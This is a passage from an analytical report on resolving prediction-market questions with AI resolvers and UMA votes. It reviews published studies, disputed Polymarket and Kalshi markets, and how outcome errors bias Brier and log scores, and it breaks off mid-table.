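Extra agents help only if they can find different things. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a sanctions listing exists, and each of three agents has a two-thirds chance of finding it if it does. If their chances are independent, three empty searches lower the probability to 1.6%. If they all rely on the same search engine and would all miss the listing when that engine has not indexed it, the first empty search lowers the probability to 12.5% and the other two leave it there.

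### Independent votes and debate

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested how much extra models help. For each of 1,189 resolved Kalshi questions, Kota retrieved up to ten sources published no later than a day after the resolution date. Three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, read the same sources and answered Yes or No with a confidence level. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 nano when describing the method but GPT-4o in the results. In a second version, each model also saw the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

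| Method | Agreement with Kalshi |
|---|---|
| Always answering No | 59.0% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of three | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by just 12 questions. Three independent models that were each right 82% of the time would have reached about 91% by majority vote. These models were far from independent. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

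One reason is that the models had the same gaps in their evidence. For a question about whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered No, but Kalshi had recorded Yes. For a question about whether the S&P 500 would pass 6,699.99, the search returned only old forecasts, and all three incorrectly answered No. The models had to choose Yes or No, so they could not report that the evidence was missing.

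Kota attributes the poor result after debate to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the figures do not support this explanation. Across all three models, debate turned 45 correct answers into wrong ones and 43 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of two out of 3,567. Yet each model ended up five to eight points less accurate than when it worked alone, so most of the drop must have occurred before the debate. A difference in the first-round prompts might explain it. The experiment shows that this debating system did badly, but it is weak evidence against debate in general.

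Kota's most useful result, on which answers to trust, comes from dividing the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Questions | Agreement with Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, low confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split | 211 | 57.8% |

The first row covers 47% of the questions. Kota set the confidence cutoff using the same questions, so it may work less well on new ones. The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,189 questions, because they came from only 703 markets. The weighted vote agreed with Kalshi on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of those about companies.

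### Agreement with a vote

Disputed markets should be a harder test. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models for the correct resolution of 259 Polymarket markets that had resolved after at least one dispute. They ran each model three times and used its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final resolution on 232 markets (89.6%), and the weakest model matched it on 71.4%.

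A resolver can match UMA and still be wrong, because UMA defines the correct vote as the one that won. If the recorded outcome was wrong in 5% of these markets, DeepSeek's real accuracy could be anywhere from 84.6% (if it repeated all of those errors) to 94.6% (if it avoided them all). Agreement with UMA is the right measure for a trader who wants to predict R, but someone who wants to replace the voters with a better resolver needs to know whether DeepSeek or UMA was right when they disagreed.

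The models may also have had access to the answer. Wen and colleagues prompted them to use only information from before UMA's decision but had no other safeguard, and a web search can easily return later pages. The agreement rate also depends on how evenly the outcomes were divided. If 80% of the markets had resolved to No, a model that always answered No would have matched 80% of them.

In a second test, four models had to predict from a market's rules and dates whether anyone would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 markets had been disputed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models scored between 40% and 57%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend mainly on events in the world and that the wording provides only a weak signal. That may be true, but the 40% score is more than six standard errors below chance, and reversing that model's answers would have given 60%, better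 than any of the four. The text must therefore contain some signal, which this model interpreted the wrong way round. The signal could be as simple as the market's subject.

It would be easy to put the three headline results in a ranking, but they measure different things.

| Study | Questions | Evidence | Standard for a correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | AI-written, filtered for ease of resolution | Live web search | An expert's own resolution | About 95% |
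| Kota | Kalshi markets | Up to ten shared sources | Kalshi's ruling | 83.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Disputed Polymarket markets | Web search by each model | UMA's final resolution | 89.6% |

Kota's lower figure might reflect weaker models, worse evidence or harder questions. To find out which resolver is best, somebody would have to run all three on the same questions and check the answers by hand.

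### Changing the definition

Even with complete evidence, an AI resolver has to apply the definition in the criteria, not its own understanding of the term. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using the kind of design that the previous section suggested for forecasts. They asked three models to label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, taken from published datasets and studies. As a control, they reworded some definitions without changing the rules. The models could also answer "indeterminate" if a text lacked a fact that the definition required.

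The table gives the average share of labels that differed between two definitions and between two wordings of one definition. Each range covers the three models.

| Concept | Different definition | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
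| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |

Changing the definition always had a larger effect than changing the wording, so the models did respond to the rules. In one text, about a dozen people protested outside a high school. All three models counted this as a protest when the definition required three people, but not when it required 50. In another, a minister survived a stabbing, which counted as an assassination only under the definition that includes failed attempts.

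The highest figures in both columns, 61.0% and 22.2%, are misleading. Both come from Claude Sonnet 5's labels for fake news. The texts were single-sentence claims without the facts about the news outlet that some definitions require. Sonnet received them in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. When it relabelled one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. The 61.0% mostly reflects which label Sonnet chose for each batch, so the 600 texts are closer to 12 independent observations. Without this case, the highest figures are 53.7% for definitions and 15.2% for wording.

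Mamaev and colleagues also chose many borderline texts for the protest and assassination categories, so ordinary news would probably produce smaller differences. For hate speech, the models labeled at most 3.3% of texts positive under any definition, which left little room for disagreement.

A model can be sensitive to a definition and still apply it incorrectly. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that the narrower one required the attack to succeed, so every text that met it should also have met the broader one. Yet of the texts that models classified as meeting the narrower definition, they classified between 4.5% and 9.6% as not meeting the broader one, depending on the model. Forecasting models showed the same inconsistency between narrow and broad criteria.

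A forecasting question's base rate can depend heavily on the definition it uses and on the default answer for unclear cases. Google's Gemma model classified 9.1% of 3,249 texts as protests under the strictest definition and 68.6% of the same texts under the loosest. Under the strictest definition, it labeled another 63.2% indeterminate. Resolving all of those as No would leave the share of Yes at 9.1%, while resolving them as Yes would raise it to 72.3%.

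### A procedure for resolving questions in bulk

A researcher with a thousand questions could begin with three AI resolvers from different developers, each running its own searches. The resolvers should be given the same criteria as the forecasters, but not the forecasts or one another's answers. Each needs a "cannot tell" option. UMA's AI resolver has a similar option, "Too Early", and according to Kota costs about half a cent per question, so running several resolvers is affordable.

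The researcher should save the named source when the question's window closes, because the page may change later. One question in the set by Bosse and colleagues was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between October and December 2025. In January, Gemini checked the current page, found a "last updated" date inside the window and gave an answer. With one prompt, Opus 4.5 recognised that the current page could not settle the question, and with another it found copies from the right dates in an internet archive. If the answer is No, the researcher should also save the searches and any complete register that the resolver checked.

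A person should decide whenever the resolvers disagree, one of them cannot determine the answer, or the named source is missing. A person should also check a No based only on a search that found nothing, if few outlets would have reported the event. How much confidence to require from the resolvers depends on how much review time is worth spending to avoid errors. In Kota's data, accepting every unanimous answer would have let through 114 errors. Accepting only unanimous answers with high confidence would have let through 12, but it would have sent another 415 questions to a person, which is about 90 hours of work at 13 minutes each.

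Some wrong answers will still be unanimous and confident, so the researcher needs to check a random sample of the accepted answers. The checker should resolve each question before seeing the AI's answer. Even if 100 checks find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 checks, or nearly 100 hours.

The researcher should also count false Yeses, false Noes and missed annulments separately, because a resolver that mostly misses events distorts scores differently from one that errs equally in both directions. The sample from Bosse and colleagues contains two wrong answers, too few to tell which kind of resolver theirs is.

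## When the outcome is disputed

A checker can mark a recorded answer as wrong only if the question has a right answer. In several large prediction-market disputes, traders agreed about nearly everything that had happened but disagreed about whether the answer was Yes. These disputes are useful natural experiments because the facts stay the same while people read the criteria differently.

### What counts as an invasion, a performance or a suit

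Early on 3 January 2026, US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro from his compound in Caracas, in a raid that killed 75 people. Quartz reports that traders had wagered more than $10.5 million on Polymarket on whether the US would invade Venezuela, most of it in a contract with a 31 January deadline. For Yes to win, there had to be a US military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket announced that a "snatch-and-extract mission" did not meet this condition, and the price of Yes fell below 5 cents.

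One trader objected that a military incursion and the kidnapping of a head of state are plainly an invasion. That is a good argument about the headline question but a weak one under the criteria, which concern the offensive's purpose. A better argument for Yes is that President Trump said the US would "run" Venezuela. If the raid was the first step towards running the country, its purpose was control. Polymarket answered that Trump had also referred to talks with the Venezuelan government, and that his statement alone was not enough. A complete account of what the soldiers did would not have settled the dispute, because the criteria depend on intention.

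The same raid made money for people who had bet on a different event. One anonymous account had bet about $30,000 that Maduro would be removed from power by the end of January, and it briefly showed a gain of more than $436,000.

In February, the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the Super Bowl halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics, but she had no microphone and did not audibly sing. According to the law firm Steptoe, traders had exchanged $47.3 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket on whether she would "perform". Polymarket decided that being there live and in person counted as performing, and settled on Yes.

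Kalshi's rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", which seems to point to No. But Kalshi considered it unclear whether she had sung, and used a clause that lets it settle ambiguities at its own discretion. It froze trading and paid the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Kalshi had defined the word quite well, so its dispute was about whether she had sung, while Polymarket's was about what the word meant.

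In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others said it was not one without a tie or a matching set. More evidence would not have helped, because they disagreed about what counts as a suit. Wen and colleagues describe how people proposed and disputed both answers before UMA's token holders voted for No. The market had drawn over $200 million in trading.

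Liu, Yang and colleagues argue in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) that an underspecified market may have no single correct outcome. If so, neither answer to the suit question is an outcome error, and a forecaster who gave Yes 80% was clearly wrong only about the vote. The Venezuela case is less extreme because its rule excluded some things that people might call an invasion.

### A clause that anticipated the argument

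Two platforms can settle related questions differently and both be right. In May 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether the Senate would confirm a new chair of the US Federal Reserve by 15 May. Polymarket asked whether the existing chair, Jerome Powell, would leave the post by 16 May. The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh in time, but Powell stayed on as chair during the handover, so Kalshi's contract settled on Yes and Polymarket's on No.

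Under Polymarket's rule, the scheduled end of Powell's term did not by itself count as his departure, and he would not count as having left if he continued "on a temporary basis". This settled in advance any argument that he had in effect left because his term was over and his successor was ready. *When confirmation isn't departure*, by the market-data firm speculamarkets, reports that Polymarket's price for Yes fell from 89 cents late on Friday 15 May to about 7 cents four hours later, although nothing about the handover had changed. The firm attributes the fall to traders finally reading the clause.

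This is plausible, but the prices are weak evidence of what traders believed. Only $51 had changed hands in the 24 hours before the first price, so it may have been an old price that nobody had corrected. By the second price, the 24-hour total was about $14,000.

### When a bitcoin sale happens

Polymarket offered a contract on whether Strategy, a company known for buying large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin before the deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards. UMA's voters chose No. Two investors then sued Polymarket, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026).

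The investors argue for Yes because the question was about a sale, and the sale took place in time. The argument for No is that nobody could have shown a sale by the deadline, so the market should close on what the public knew then. Both rules are reasonable, but they define different events. The first requires a sale in May, while the second also requires the company to announce it in May. A forecaster who expected a small sale near the end of the month and then a routine filing in June should have given the first event a high probability and the second a low one.

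One added sentence, such as "A sale counts on the date it takes place, even if the company discloses it later," could have prevented the dispute. The market would then have had to stay open until the next filing. Some critics alleged deliberate abuse, not just careless drafting. The analyst Eric Conner, quoted in The Defiant, accused large token holders of using ambiguous rules to save their own bets.

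### The "permanent" peace deal

Two weeks after the Strategy deadline, Polymarket had a larger dispute over both a word and a date. The question was whether the US and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal by 15 June. A qualifying agreement had to "explicitly indicate" that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or use equivalent language. The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* reports that it also had to be either a signed treaty or an agreement both governments had definitively confirmed in public. Temporary ceasefires and statements of progress did not count.

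On Saturday 13 June, Pakistan's prime minister announced a deal that included the "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts". Details that came out over the next two days showed that the deal was a memorandum of understanding that reopened the Strait of Hormuz and gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Trump signed a document on 17 June, two days after the deadline.

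Supporters of Yes relied on the word "permanent" in the announcement and on public statements from both governments. Trump had written on 14 June that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed the memorandum (The Block, *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, 2026). Supporters of No objected that a 60-day arrangement leading to further talks is not permanent, and that the agreement was not complete until the signing.

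The first objection gets some support from the rules of a later Polymarket question, which the data site Struct reproduces. According to these rules, the June agreement was to lead to a "final deal" endorsed by the United Nations Security Council. But an agreement can end the fighting permanently and leave other matters, such as Iran's nuclear programme, to a later agreement. The second objection is weaker if both governments had already confirmed the deal, because the rule did not require a signature in that case.

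UMA's voters chose Yes. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports the result and argues that No was the obvious answer because the two sides kept attacking each other. This argument confuses the question's headline with its resolution criteria. The criteria depended on what the agreement indicated, so a deal that promised permanent peace and then collapsed would still qualify.

Prices moved well before the vote ended. One trader who had bet on No told CTech that selling after the first reports of an agreement would already have meant an 80% loss. The trader did not sell and lost the entire stake.

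Polymarket had the same question with several deadlines, which makes the difference between the two objections easy to see.

| Reading of the agreement | By 15 June | By 30 June | By 31 July | By 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and confirmed by 15 June | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent, but not complete until 17 June | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only an interim deal | No | Needs a later deal | Needs a later deal | Needs a later deal |

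The first row prevailed. In mid-June, Struct showed Yes at 100% for all four deadlines. The timing objection would have changed one answer, while the objection to "permanent" could have changed all four.

### Whose word counts, and who may clarify the rule

In March 2026, Polymarket had a $12 million question on whether Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would talk that month. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, he said, "I have." His answer seems like strong evidence that they talked in March, because the war was only two weeks old and a conversation about it almost had to fall in that month. But Chinese state media, which often report the leaders' calls, never confirmed one.

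*Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for the financial magazine Barron's, traces what happened next. On 29 March the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents after a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a Yes vote on Discord, the chat service where token holders debate disputes. There was no fresh news of a call. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" of a conversation in March. Dozens of voters switched sides, the price collapsed and the question resolved to No.

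People in this dispute needed to know whether one participant's word was enough, not anything new about Trump or Xi. The first strong evidence on that question came from a voter, and the second came from Polymarket. A trader who bought Yes at 96 cents may have been right about the phone call.

Polymarket's clarification arrived after trading had begun, as in the Venezuela case. Voters who follow one published reading will give more consistent answers than voters who each interpret the rule themselves. But clarifications also let the platform influence a decision it describes as independent. If they narrow the rule, they are unfair to earlier traders, who paid for a contract with a wider one. Polymarket's promise not to change a question's fundamental intent helps only if people agree on what that intent was.

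### Voters with money on the answer

A resolver who has bet on a question has a reason to favour one answer. For Barron's, Devor randomly sampled 50 Polymarket questions that UMA voters had decided over a recent four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the question, and every such voter voted the way they had bet. Two voters in the Trump–Xi dispute, for example, had bet on No and voted No.

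UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Polymarket replied that the penalty for incorrect votes discourages people from voting against "a verifiable outcome". Lambur had earlier told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion".

Even honest voters would produce the perfect match between votes and bets, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is No will buy No and vote No. A better test of whether bets influenced votes would look at people who bought before the disputed event, when they could not have known which reading of the rule would help them. If those holding Yes then voted Yes much more often than voters with no bet, their bets probably affected their judgment.

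Lambur's reply has merit, because if the same answers would have won without the conflicted votes, those votes did not directly add any false outcomes to the record. But the reply doesn't rule out indirect influence, since the same penalty gives voters a reason to follow a large holder who announces a choice. Polymarket's reply works best where the answer is easy to verify, which was true of few disputes in this section.

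*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a similar analysis by the Wall Street Journal connected at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that a voter had a stake in about one dispute in five. That is far below the 72% in the Barron's sample. Chance can't explain the gap, since 36 positives in a random sample of 50 would imply a true share of about 58% to 83%. The two newsrooms may have covered different periods, included different kinds of dispute or used different methods to connect voters with traders. Until someone reconciles the figures, the safest conclusion is that such conflicts are common.

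Votes are also concentrated. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets controlled more than half of the tokens used in disputes. A trader who lost money on the Iran question calculated that seven wallets had 50.3% of the votes in that case and that all seven voted Yes. The trader's conclusion that seven participants had decided the outcome goes too far, because The Block reported over 99% of voting power behind Yes while the vote was open. If that share held, nearly all the other votes were also for Yes.

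Liu and colleagues describe how manipulation could be profitable. Once the true outcome is clear, contracts on the false one cost almost nothing. An attacker can buy them, win the vote for the false answer and collect $1 for each. They compared the money at risk in past markets with the tokens staked by voters, and found 24 markets in which the possible gain was too large for even the whole stake to deter an attack. By Devor's figures, all of UMA's tokens were worth only about $46 million in May 2026.

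Liu and colleagues describe a failed settlement in a $7 million market from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the US before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but somebody proposed Yes, others challenged the proposal, and the vote confirmed Yes. Unlike the suit question, this one had a correct answer, so the recorded Yes is an outcome error.

Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to more trusted reviewers, who could take the stakes of voters who backed a false answer. This would have helped with the mineral deal but not with Zelensky's jacket, and they accept that penalties make no sense where the correct answer is undefined.

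### How often people dispute an outcome

Published dispute rates differ by a factor of seven, mostly because they use different denominators. Two of the figures in the table come from *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which assembled records of Polymarket's markets, trades and resolutions up to 1 September 2026.

| Source | What was disputed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
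| Wen and colleagues | 558 markets | 140,582 markets listed by 27 October 2025 | 0.40% |
| Jia and colleagues | 2,358 markets | Markets settled through UMA | Under 1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 disputes | 2,123,464 proposed answers | 0.20% |
| Polymarket, in Devor | Markets that went to a vote | All Polymarket markets in the previous 12 months | 0.21% |
| Kota | Proposed answers | All proposals to UMA | About 1.5% |

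A market can have more than one dispute, so a count of disputes exceeds a count of disputed markets. Some disputes end without a vote, so a count of votes misses them. The denominators vary even more. Wen and colleagues included markets that were still trading and might be disputed later. Polymarket counts all its markets, including cryptocurrency price markets that settle from a data feed and can never reach a UMA vote. Kota's 1.5% may describe an earlier period or include UMA's other customers.

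Only a small share of Polymarket questions are disputed, but the number of disputes has grown with the platform. Devor counted 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. Chepkova reports over 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by mid-May.

A dispute can arise even when nobody finds the question ambiguous. Liu and colleagues found that in 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026, the winning answer was "too early" in 53.9%, Yes in 24.8%, No in 19.3% and "unknown" in 2.0%. "Too early" means that somebody proposed an answer before the rules allowed it, and that answer may later have proved correct. So the dispute rate overstates how often people disagree about meaning. It also leaves out every doubtful answer that nobody thought worth a $750 bond to challenge.

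The dispute rate differs widely between subjects. In Wen and colleagues' sample, 31.5% of disputes were about sports, 20.4% about politics and 16.7% about cryptocurrency. Sports has the largest share, but it also has many markets, and its rate of disputes per market is not the highest. The last column below divides each subject's share of disputes by its number of markets in the later dataset from Jia and colleagues, scaled so that sports equals 1.

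| Subject | Share of disputes | Number of markets | Dispute rate compared with sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 31.5% | 357,359 | 1 |
| Cryptocurrency | 16.7% | 243,242 | 0.8 |
| Politics | 20.4% | 46,883 | 4.9 |

The comparison is rough because the two datasets end almost a year apart and their subject categories may differ, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly five to one. Few political events have an official scorer, so their outcomes are easier to dispute than the result of a football match.

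Dispute rates can vary further within a subject. Suppose 2% of a platform's markets are about wars and treaties, and 5% of those are disputed, compared with 0.1% of all other markets. The overall rate is then just under 0.2%, close to the figure Polymarket quotes. A researcher who builds a benchmark from war and treaty questions, because they are interesting and hard to predict, would see disputes about 25 times as often as the overall rate suggests.

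### Ways to settle an unclear question

Platforms have several ways to end a dispute that the criteria do not resolve. The table shows what someone who bought a Yes contract for 60 cents would receive under each, if the last trade before the freeze was at 26 cents.

| Method | Payment for the Yes contract | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | $1 or nothing | Zelensky's suit |
| Even split | 50¢ | A UMA vote for "unknown" |
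| Last traded price | 26¢ | Cardi B on Kalshi |
| Refund | 60¢ | Polymarket, after a vote it disagreed with |
| Annulment | None; forecasts receive no score | Questions whose data source never published |

A forced answer is sometimes plainly inadequate. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) reports that officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but Polymarket could mark only one of them as the winner. Also in 2024, UMA's voters had to decide whether Barron Trump, a son of Donald Trump, had been involved in launching a crypto token. They chose No, which Lambur described to DL News as "the least bad answer" to an ambiguous question.

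An even split treats both sides alike but can produce large gains and losses. Someone who bought Yes for 5 cents, thinking it very unlikely, receives 50 cents, ten times what they paid. Paying the last traded price avoids this and reflects traders' estimate when trading stopped, but it gives traders a reason to push the price just before a freeze.

Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes Kalshi's Cardi B payment as essentially a refund, but only people who had bought at the last price (26 cents for Yes) got back exactly what they had paid. Someone who paid 60 cents for Yes lost 34 cents, and someone who paid 10 cents made 16.

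A real refund returns what each trader paid. Devor reports that Polymarket refunded traders in one case because it firmly believed that UMA's vote was wrong. The payments therefore didn't match the vote, and a dataset built from UMA's votes would contain the answer that Polymarket rejected. The choice of method also changes forecasters' scores, as the next section shows.

### What US regulation requires

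A trader who had bet on Yes in the Cardi B market took the dispute to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that oversees Kalshi. The trader claimed that Kalshi's settlement broke federal law and asked for about $3,700. According to Steptoe, the agency responded that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks, which it does not write or dictate. Federal law does forbid exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. This gives exchanges a reason to avoid vague terms and unreliable sources, but it does not specify how they should define "perform".

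In February 2026, the agency left the wording to the platforms. It has since issued a rule and a further proposal on event contracts (ReadWrite, *Event Contracts*, 2026), so the February position may be out of date. Any US requirement may have little effect on the data that researchers use most. Devor notes that the vast majority of Polymarket's trading is on its international platform, and that its newer US platform does not use UMA.

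Steptoe's drafting advice to platforms largely matches the advice for question writers described earlier, but it is meant to help platforms avoid lawsuits and is not a legal standard.

### What a benchmark inherits

Researchers who take questions from a prediction market usually copy the recorded outcomes too, so they inherit every decision described above. A benchmark built from Polymarket records that Cardi B performed, while one built from Kalshi has a payment of 26 cents and no Yes or No. The Forecast-Dojo benchmark accepts only final prices very close to $1 or zero, so its method would exclude the Kalshi question. A cruder method that rounds to the nearest dollar would record No and penalise a model for predicting Yes, the outcome Polymarket accepted.

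The benchmark also needs the rule as it stood when the model made its forecast. If the researcher downloads the Trump–Xi question after it has resolved, the text may include Polymarket's clarification, which nearly reveals the answer. Using the original text is fairer, but the model then has to predict both the phone call and the clarification, so its score partly measures how well it can guess what Polymarket will say.

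Dates are also a problem because a market can resolve days after the event, with a delay that depends on the dispute process. Fan and colleagues therefore dated each event by the first web report that met the market's rule. Other researchers, such as Jia and colleagues, count back from settlement. Their test uses 120 resolved markets, and one of the three forecasts comes 24 hours before settlement. In a market that goes to a vote, the event may be several days old by then, and the remaining uncertainty is about how people will vote.

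Market prices from that period are a poor benchmark for an AI forecaster, for the same reason. Trading rarely stops for a dispute. Jia and colleagues found that 2,347 of their 2,358 disputed markets had trades within 24 hours of the first dispute, and that trading peaked about seven hours after it. A model that gave the Trump–Xi question 40% on 29 March, when the market was at 96.5%, would have scored much better than the market on that question, possibly without any information about the vote that the traders were trying to predict.

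One decision can settle several questions in a benchmark. The vote on the Iran deal determined the answers for four deadlines, so a model whose forecasts were based on a different meaning of "permanent" would get four bad scores for a single difference in interpretation. Researchers should treat questions settled by the same decision as a single case when calculating the uncertainty of the average score.

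One platform can also copy another's resolution. The play-money site Manifold had its own version of the Iran question, *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30?*, with a rule that it resolves according to Polymarket. Matching answers on the two sites are therefore no extra evidence that the answer is correct.

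## Calculating scores when recorded outcomes may be wrong or missing

A researcher who copies outcomes from a market or gets them from an AI resolver will have some wrong outcomes and some missing ones. The effect on scores depends on the number of errors, their direction, and which forecasts they affect.

### Random errors look like overconfidence

Suppose a resolver makes mistakes at random: whatever the true answer is, it records the opposite with probability e. An event of probability q can then enter the record as a Yes in two ways. Either it happens and the resolver is right, or it does not happen and the resolver is wrong:

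P(recorded Yes) = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

Suppose e is 5%, close to the error rate that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their resolver. If a model correctly gives events a 98% chance, the resolver records Yes for only 93.2% of them (5% + 0.9 × 98%). It records Yes for 6.8% of events with a 2% chance, and at 50% the errors cancel. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks overconfident, because likely events seem to happen less often than it predicted and unlikely ones more often.

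The gap between the forecast and the recorded frequency is e(2q − 1), which is at most 5 percentage points here. The calibration term of the Brier score squares that gap, so random errors at this rate add at most 0.0025 to a calibrated model's term. If the term is much larger, these errors can't be the only cause.

Resolvers often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Let m be the share of true Yeses that the resolver records as No, and f the share of true Noes that it records as Yes. Then

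P(recorded Yes) = f + (1 − m − f)q

A resolver that relies on finding a news report might miss 10% of events and wrongly record Yes for 1% of non-events. It would record Yes for 88.2% of events with a 98% chance, 45.5% of those with a 50% chance and 2.8% of those with a 2% chance. If m is the miss rate and f is the rate of false Yes records, the errors cancel at a probability of f/(m + f), or about 9%, instead of at 50%. Every forecast above that looks too high, so the model seems to lean towards Yes. But if 30% of the events really happen, this resolver is wrong on only 3.7% of questions, fewer than the random one. The total error rate is therefore not enough to work out how the errors changed a calibration curve.

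### How errors can reverse a Brier ranking

Random errors in recorded outcomes partly offset each other, because some worsen a model's Brier score and others improve it. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to each of 1,000 events, and 900 of them happen. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, about 45 hits become misses, each adding 0.8 to the total score, and about 5 misses become hits, each subtracting 0.8. The average score rises from 0.090 to 0.122. It would have risen to 0.130 if all 50 errors had turned hits into misses.

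For the general case, let p be the forecast and y the true answer, 1 or 0. The expected recorded score is

(1 − e)(p − y)² + e(p − (1 − y))²

Whichever value y takes, one of the two squares is p² and the other is (1 − p)². The second square is therefore p² + (1 − p)² minus the first, and substituting that gives

(1 − 2e)(p − y)² + e[p² + (1 − p)²]

The first part is the true score, slightly shrunk. The second part is a penalty that depends only on the forecast. The bracket measures how extreme the forecast is. This "extremity" is 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. At a 5% error rate, the penalty per question is 0.05 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and 0.025 for a forecast of 50%.

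This penalty can make the worse of two forecasters rank first. For example, one model might give a 98% probability to events that happen 98% of the time, while another gives them 93%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier, correct outcomes | Expected Brier, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0196 | 0.0657 |
| 93% | 0.0221 | 0.0634 |

Asking more questions would not help, since these are already the long-run averages. But two forecasters' average extremity can differ by at most 0.5, so random errors at a 5% rate cannot reverse a true gap of more than about 0.028 (0.05 × 0.5 / 0.9).

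Weather forecasters have the same problem with faulty observations. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that a proper score then favours good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. In the example, the best report is 93.2%, the probability that the resolver will record Yes. A forecaster who knows about the errors therefore has a reason to hedge, although doing so improves its expected Brier score by only 0.0023, or about 3.5%.

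### The log score suffers more

Under the log score, the same hedge, from 98% to 93.2%, improves the expected score by 13%, from −0.285 to −0.248. The next table shows why. In each row, the forecaster reports the true probability.

| True probability | Brier, correct outcomes | Brier, 5% errors | Log, correct outcomes | Log, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 | −0.325 | −0.413 |
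| 98% | 0.020 | 0.066 | −0.098 | −0.285 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.051 | −0.008 | −0.353 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.050 | −0.001 | −0.461 |

When 5% of recorded outcomes are wrong, the Brier score still improves as the forecaster learns more, though it levels off at 0.05. The log score improves up to a point and then gets worse without limit. Each further nine after the decimal point in the forecast worsens the score by about 0.115, which is the error rate times the natural logarithm of 10. An honest forecaster who is nearly certain, with good reason, therefore gets a worse log score than one who knows less.

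Forecasts this extreme may be rare. Paleka and colleagues therefore analyse a milder case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With random errors at rate e, an honest forecaster's average log score is −(½ + e). They compare it with a forecaster who clamps, meaning that it raises any forecast below a limit t to t and lowers any above 1 − t to 1 − t. The clamped forecaster's average is

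−[½ + e − t(1 + 2e) − ln(1 − t)]

This is highest at t = 2e/(1 + 2e), where clamping gains 2e − ln(1 + 2e) over honest reporting. The gain is positive for every error rate between zero and one half. At a 5% error rate, the best limit is 9.1%, because the clamped forecaster must give one number to every event with a true probability between 0% and 9.1%, and the resolver records Yes for an average of 9.1% of those events.

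Clamping is also a crude way to hedge. A forecaster who knows the error rate e can do better by reporting, for each question, the probability of a recorded Yes, which is e + (1 − 2e)q.

| Strategy | Average log score, correct outcomes | Average log score, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
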